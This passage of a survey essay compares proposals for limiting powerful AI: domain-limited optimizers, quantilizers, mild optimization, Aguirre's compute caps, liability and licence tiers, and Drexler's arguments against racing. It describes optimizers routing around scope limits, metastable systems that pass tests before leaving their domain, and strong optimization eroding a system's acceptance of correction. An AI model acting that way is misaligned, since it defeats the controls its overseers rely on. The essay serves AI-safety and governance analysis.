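Advocates of "Tool AI" share Drexler's confidence in containment, but they want to forbid one combination of abilities. They use the term more loosely than Gwern does, because their tools may act without approval. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarizes the view of the physicist Max Tegmark, who lists three AI "superpowers": intelligence within a domain, generality and autonomy. A controllable tool has only one or two of them, as AlphaFold and self-driving cars do. Tegmark believes such tools can deliver most of what people want from AI, including new drugs and safer roads. His list doesn't include how hard a system optimizes, so an AlphaGo that searched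 a thousand times harder would still be a tool.

Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, has the most ambitious version of this view. Its *Domain-limited optimization* proposes that developers could safely build very powerful optimizers if each one optimized only a small part of the world. If it took 1,000 numbers to describe a system's surroundings, a domain-limited optimizer would steer only a few of them, however hard it steered. Dovetail compares this to electricity. A power line carries enough energy to kill people, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know that the current will stay in the wire.

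The comparison is imperfect because current doesn't search for the most rewarding way out of a wire. An optimizer compares plans by their scores, so it will tend to use a gap if the gap helps. To prevent this, a domain limit would have to cover a system's means as well as its target. The car-painting system's target is the colour of one car, but it could still use the forgotten phone to order more paint.

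Dovetail also warns that some optimizers may stay within a domain only temporarily, through *metastability*. A metastable system can stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly, as very cold, still water can freeze when somebody knocks the bottle. Such an optimizer could pass years of tests before leaving its domain.

In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail bets that mathematics can identify safe architectures without experiments on existing models, and that developers will be able to apply the results. Altair, who wrote the group's pages, concedes in *About this wiki* that most researchers would accept very few statements about this field without changes. Dovetail so far has a hypothesis but no testable design.

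### Weaker optimization, wherever the boundary is

Taylor designed quantilizers for developers who don't know which actions are dangerous. Arbital explains the idea as a game against an adversary who can make some outcomes terrible, as long as ordinary behaviour remains only moderately bad on average. A maximizer aims for a single outcome, so the adversary has to spoil only that one. A quantilizer spreads its choices over many outcomes, and the adversary can't spoil them all without making ordinary behaviour too bad on average. Developers therefore don't have to work out exactly which actions to forbid, but they do have to know that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe.

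Maier and colleagues give a more direct reason not to rely on scope limits. They argue that even with a perfect objective, training wouldn't produce a system that fully satisfied it. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data cover only part of the world, and training ends before it finds the best settings. A trained rule to stay within a permitted task would have the same three problems. Restrictions on a system's autonomy also rule out some high-scoring plans, so strong optimization favours ways around the restrictions. If this is right, the restrictions become less reliable as optimization gets stronger.

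The argument is strongest against boundaries that exist only in a model's training. It is much weaker against a program that can output only protein structures, because such a program has no other actions to discover. Maier and colleagues apply their conclusion only to general-purpose AI, so they could accept intense optimization in a system as narrow as AlphaFold.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which a proxy stays informative however hard a system optimizes for it. Supporters of intensity limits can accept that such proxies exist, but they doubt that developers of general-purpose systems can tell when they are using one.

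MIRI's governance team favours a limit on computing power for the practical reason that inspectors can count chips but can't predict a model's abilities.

### Several limits at once

Yudkowsky treats mild optimization, low impact and small tasks as complements, because each addresses some problems the others miss. His wider principle, borrowed from computer security, is to make each part as safe as possible on its own, then design the other parts on the assumption that it has a flaw.

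Yudkowsky also wants a mild system to count the optimization done by anything it builds. Otherwise it could build a machine to do the job because that takes less effort, as a clever person who has promised not to work too hard might eventually do. Under his suggestion, it might be acceptable for the system to build a second one that was just as mild, but not a maximizer, however easy that was to build. Nobody has worked out how to measure this optimization reliably.

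A related proposal would limit AI systems to goals that don't grow with the resources available. A system that maximizes profit can always use another billion dollars, while one looking for a cure for a single disease can finish. The proposal would rule out pursuing an open-ended goal even as a step towards something else.

Supporters of restraint worry less about errors in an AI system's objective than about a system that could faithfully serve one company or government and permanently impose that group's values on everyone else. In that case, making AI more obedient could make the outcome worse. Supporters would rather have many systems with modest goals, so that no single set of values determines the future.

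However, restraint is hard to define. A company could ask one system to write a plan for maximizing profit and another to carry it out. Each job has an end, but together the systems pursue the open-ended goal. Asking for the cure with the highest possible success rate may also create a task with no end, because there may always be a way to raise the rate slightly. Restrained systems would also have to stop any unrestrained rival from taking over. Supporters concede that AI systems with larger goals that matched their users' wishes could probably do this in smaller numbers.

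### Aguirre's plan

Aguirre offers the clearest plan that uses both kinds of limit. He thinks the worst dangers arise when one system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. His 2025 plan combines records of computing, caps on computing, legal liability and licences.

Companies would have to report the computation behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. The second figure corresponds to about 1,000 H100 chips. Companies could begin with quarterly estimates but would eventually have to attach cryptographic proof of the computation to each of a model's outputs.

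The total would include every computation that could have changed the output, such as training another model that supplied data. The total for a small model trained on a large one's answers would therefore include the large one's total, which removes the advantage of distillation. But Aguirre leaves out trial models that people discard using their own judgement. A company could train fifty models, let an engineer choose the best, and report only the computation behind that one.

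The caps would start at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into an output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a system in operation. Aguirre equates the rate cap to about 100,000 H100s. A system running at that rate would reach the total cap in about 116 days. No model had used 10²⁷ FLOP in training when Aguirre wrote, and the total cap is 1,000 times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

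The US government would first ask companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then require that large clusters of chips run only with regular authorization from a remote "governor". Later, the United States, China and other countries would create an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could lower the caps as methods improved or raise them if that became safe.

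Liability would discourage dangerous systems below the caps. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would face *strict* liability, so it would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible firm, and the firms would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence, including criminal ones in the worst cases.

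A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that its system qualified for one of five safe harbours:

- *Weak*: it performs below the level of human experts at its intended tasks.
- *Narrow*: it has a fixed and limited set of tasks, for which its developer designed and trained it.
- *Passive*: it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes.
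- *Small*: it uses at most a tenth of the computation that the caps allow.
- *Guaranteed*: its developer can show that it is safe, secure and controllable.

For a small system, credible estimates of computation would be enough. For any other system, an agency or approved auditor would have to accept the developer's evidence. The licences would follow a similar scale.

| Tier | Type of system | Required before training | Required before release |
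|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4 | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
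| 4 | Above either cap | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Aguirre doubts that the caps alone would stop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and treats them as a backstop against superintelligence. Computation is only a rough guide to ability, which is only a rough guide to danger. Unless a cap is quite low, it will probably allow an AGI capable of serious disruption.

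He also expects caps to become less effective as training methods improve, and harder to maintain as chips get faster. If a new method made the amount of computation largely irrelevant, governments would have to regulate systems by their abilities or risks instead.

Liability can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong long-term tool for dangers on that scale, but he includes it because governments could introduce it quickly. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law.

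The safe harbour for narrow systems is lenient, since a narrow system can be very dangerous in its own field. Aguirre partly addresses this by suggesting stricter rules for an expert AI system in virology, even if it is narrow and passive.

AI progress has also changed what the plan would involve. When Aguirre was writing, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK institute's simulated network without help are plausibly strong in all three, which would put them in tier 3. Governments would then have to apply the strictest licences to existing models, instead of using those licences to discourage companies from building such models.

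### Those who would rather use neither

Some researchers want to make AI safe without limiting it. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting a system's ability can prevent catastrophe, but they regret that it would also reduce the benefits. They think the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. For example, a designer could reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to cure cancer. A weaker system, or one that only imitates people, would be less likely to succeed.

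They suggest that a system could instead keep learning what its designer wants. The designer could comment on its actions, and the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and pick up clues from its surroundings. If this worked, the objective would improve along with the system's abilities, and neither limit would be necessary. But the system would have to keep accepting corrections as it became more capable, and Maier and colleagues expect strong optimization to undermine this.

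AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid limits. Mateusz wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded. He thought they saw unbounded AGI as the best way to get the benefits of superintelligence. This is a critic's summary, and it no longer fits OpenAI very well, because its chief scientist has since proposed limits based on pretraining loss.

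A third group would ban a level of ability, regardless of the tasks or computation involved. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban targets the danger more directly than a compute cap or a list of tasks, and better training methods wouldn't make it obsolete. But regulators would still need to know which training runs to stop, so they would probably need a compute cap as well.

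### Accident or misuse?

People who mainly fear accidents have good reason to favour an intensity limit, because it can reduce harm from an unnoticed error in the objective. But it offers little protection against deliberate misuse, since a malicious user can choose a harmful objective or, with a downloaded model, delete the decision rule.

People who mainly fear misuse have more reason to favour a scope limit, which can deny criminals the knowledge and tools they need. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human points out that somebody with enough money could already hire chemists to design a weapon, but would first have to find and persuade them. An AI system with the same skills and complete loyalty would remove both obstacles. Aguirre would therefore restrict which powerful tools developers may release to the public, even if nobody ever built AGI.

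A compute cap can also prevent misuse by stopping anyone from training the most dangerous models, but then doctors can't use those models any more than criminals can. Drexler instead wants societies to use very capable AI to build strong defences, because he expects that somebody irresponsible or malicious could deploy harmful AI whatever careful developers do.

### Can developers divide general ability?

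If developers can separate skill in chemistry from skill in persuasion, they can build a system that excels at chemistry but can't manipulate anyone. A scope limit then removes a lot of danger with little loss of usefulness. But if a system can't excel in one field without also becoming good at planning and persuasion, a narrow system will be either weak or not really narrow, and an intensity limit looks better.

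The experiments on filtered training data support the idea that developers can separate factual knowledge from a model's other abilities, but not that they can separate planning or understanding people. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to limit a model's competence than for Drexler, because his newer proposal can work with general models. It divides the models' roles, information and authority, which doesn't require dividing their abilities.

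### Must the limit bind rivals?

A company that only wants its own product to behave well can use permissions, a decision rule or both, and outsiders don't need to verify them. A government that fears a rival's laboratory needs a limit that outsiders can verify, which is the main argument for a compute cap. Someone who fears misuse by a rival state therefore has separate reasons to favour a scope limit and a compute cap.

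Drexler thinks rivals have less reason to race than they suppose. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and an AI project could multiply the total by 1,000. If every tenfold increase in a country's wealth is worth one point to it, sharing the gains equally is worth three points, while taking 90% of the new total is worth about 3.26. If failure would leave a country with what it has now, trying to take 90% makes sense only when the chance of success is above 92%. Drexler argues that no country can be that confident of winning an AI race.

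The calculation leaves out the fear that a rival will attack, which might lead a country to race even if it doesn't want a larger share. Drexler recognizes this, and wants countries to be able to check that their rivals aren't preparing to strike. His approach needs less agreement on computing power than MIRI's, but rivals would still need some way to verify what each other's AI is doing.

### How long must it last?

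Supporters of a compute cap who mainly want more time can accept that the cap will weaken. Aguirre, for example, would allow more powerful systems once people had learned to control them and had decided together to build them. A cap that held for five years could succeed if researchers used those years well.

Someone who expects people to live with superhuman AI indefinitely needs a limit that better training methods won't weaken. This favours boundaries on what a system can do, provided they hold against systems much cleverer than today's. It could also favour a decision rule such as quantilization over a compute cap, because a quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution and on *q*, so cheaper computing doesn't change it. But the rule would also have to keep applying to the system as it changed and to anything it built, and no one has yet designed a rule that provably does.
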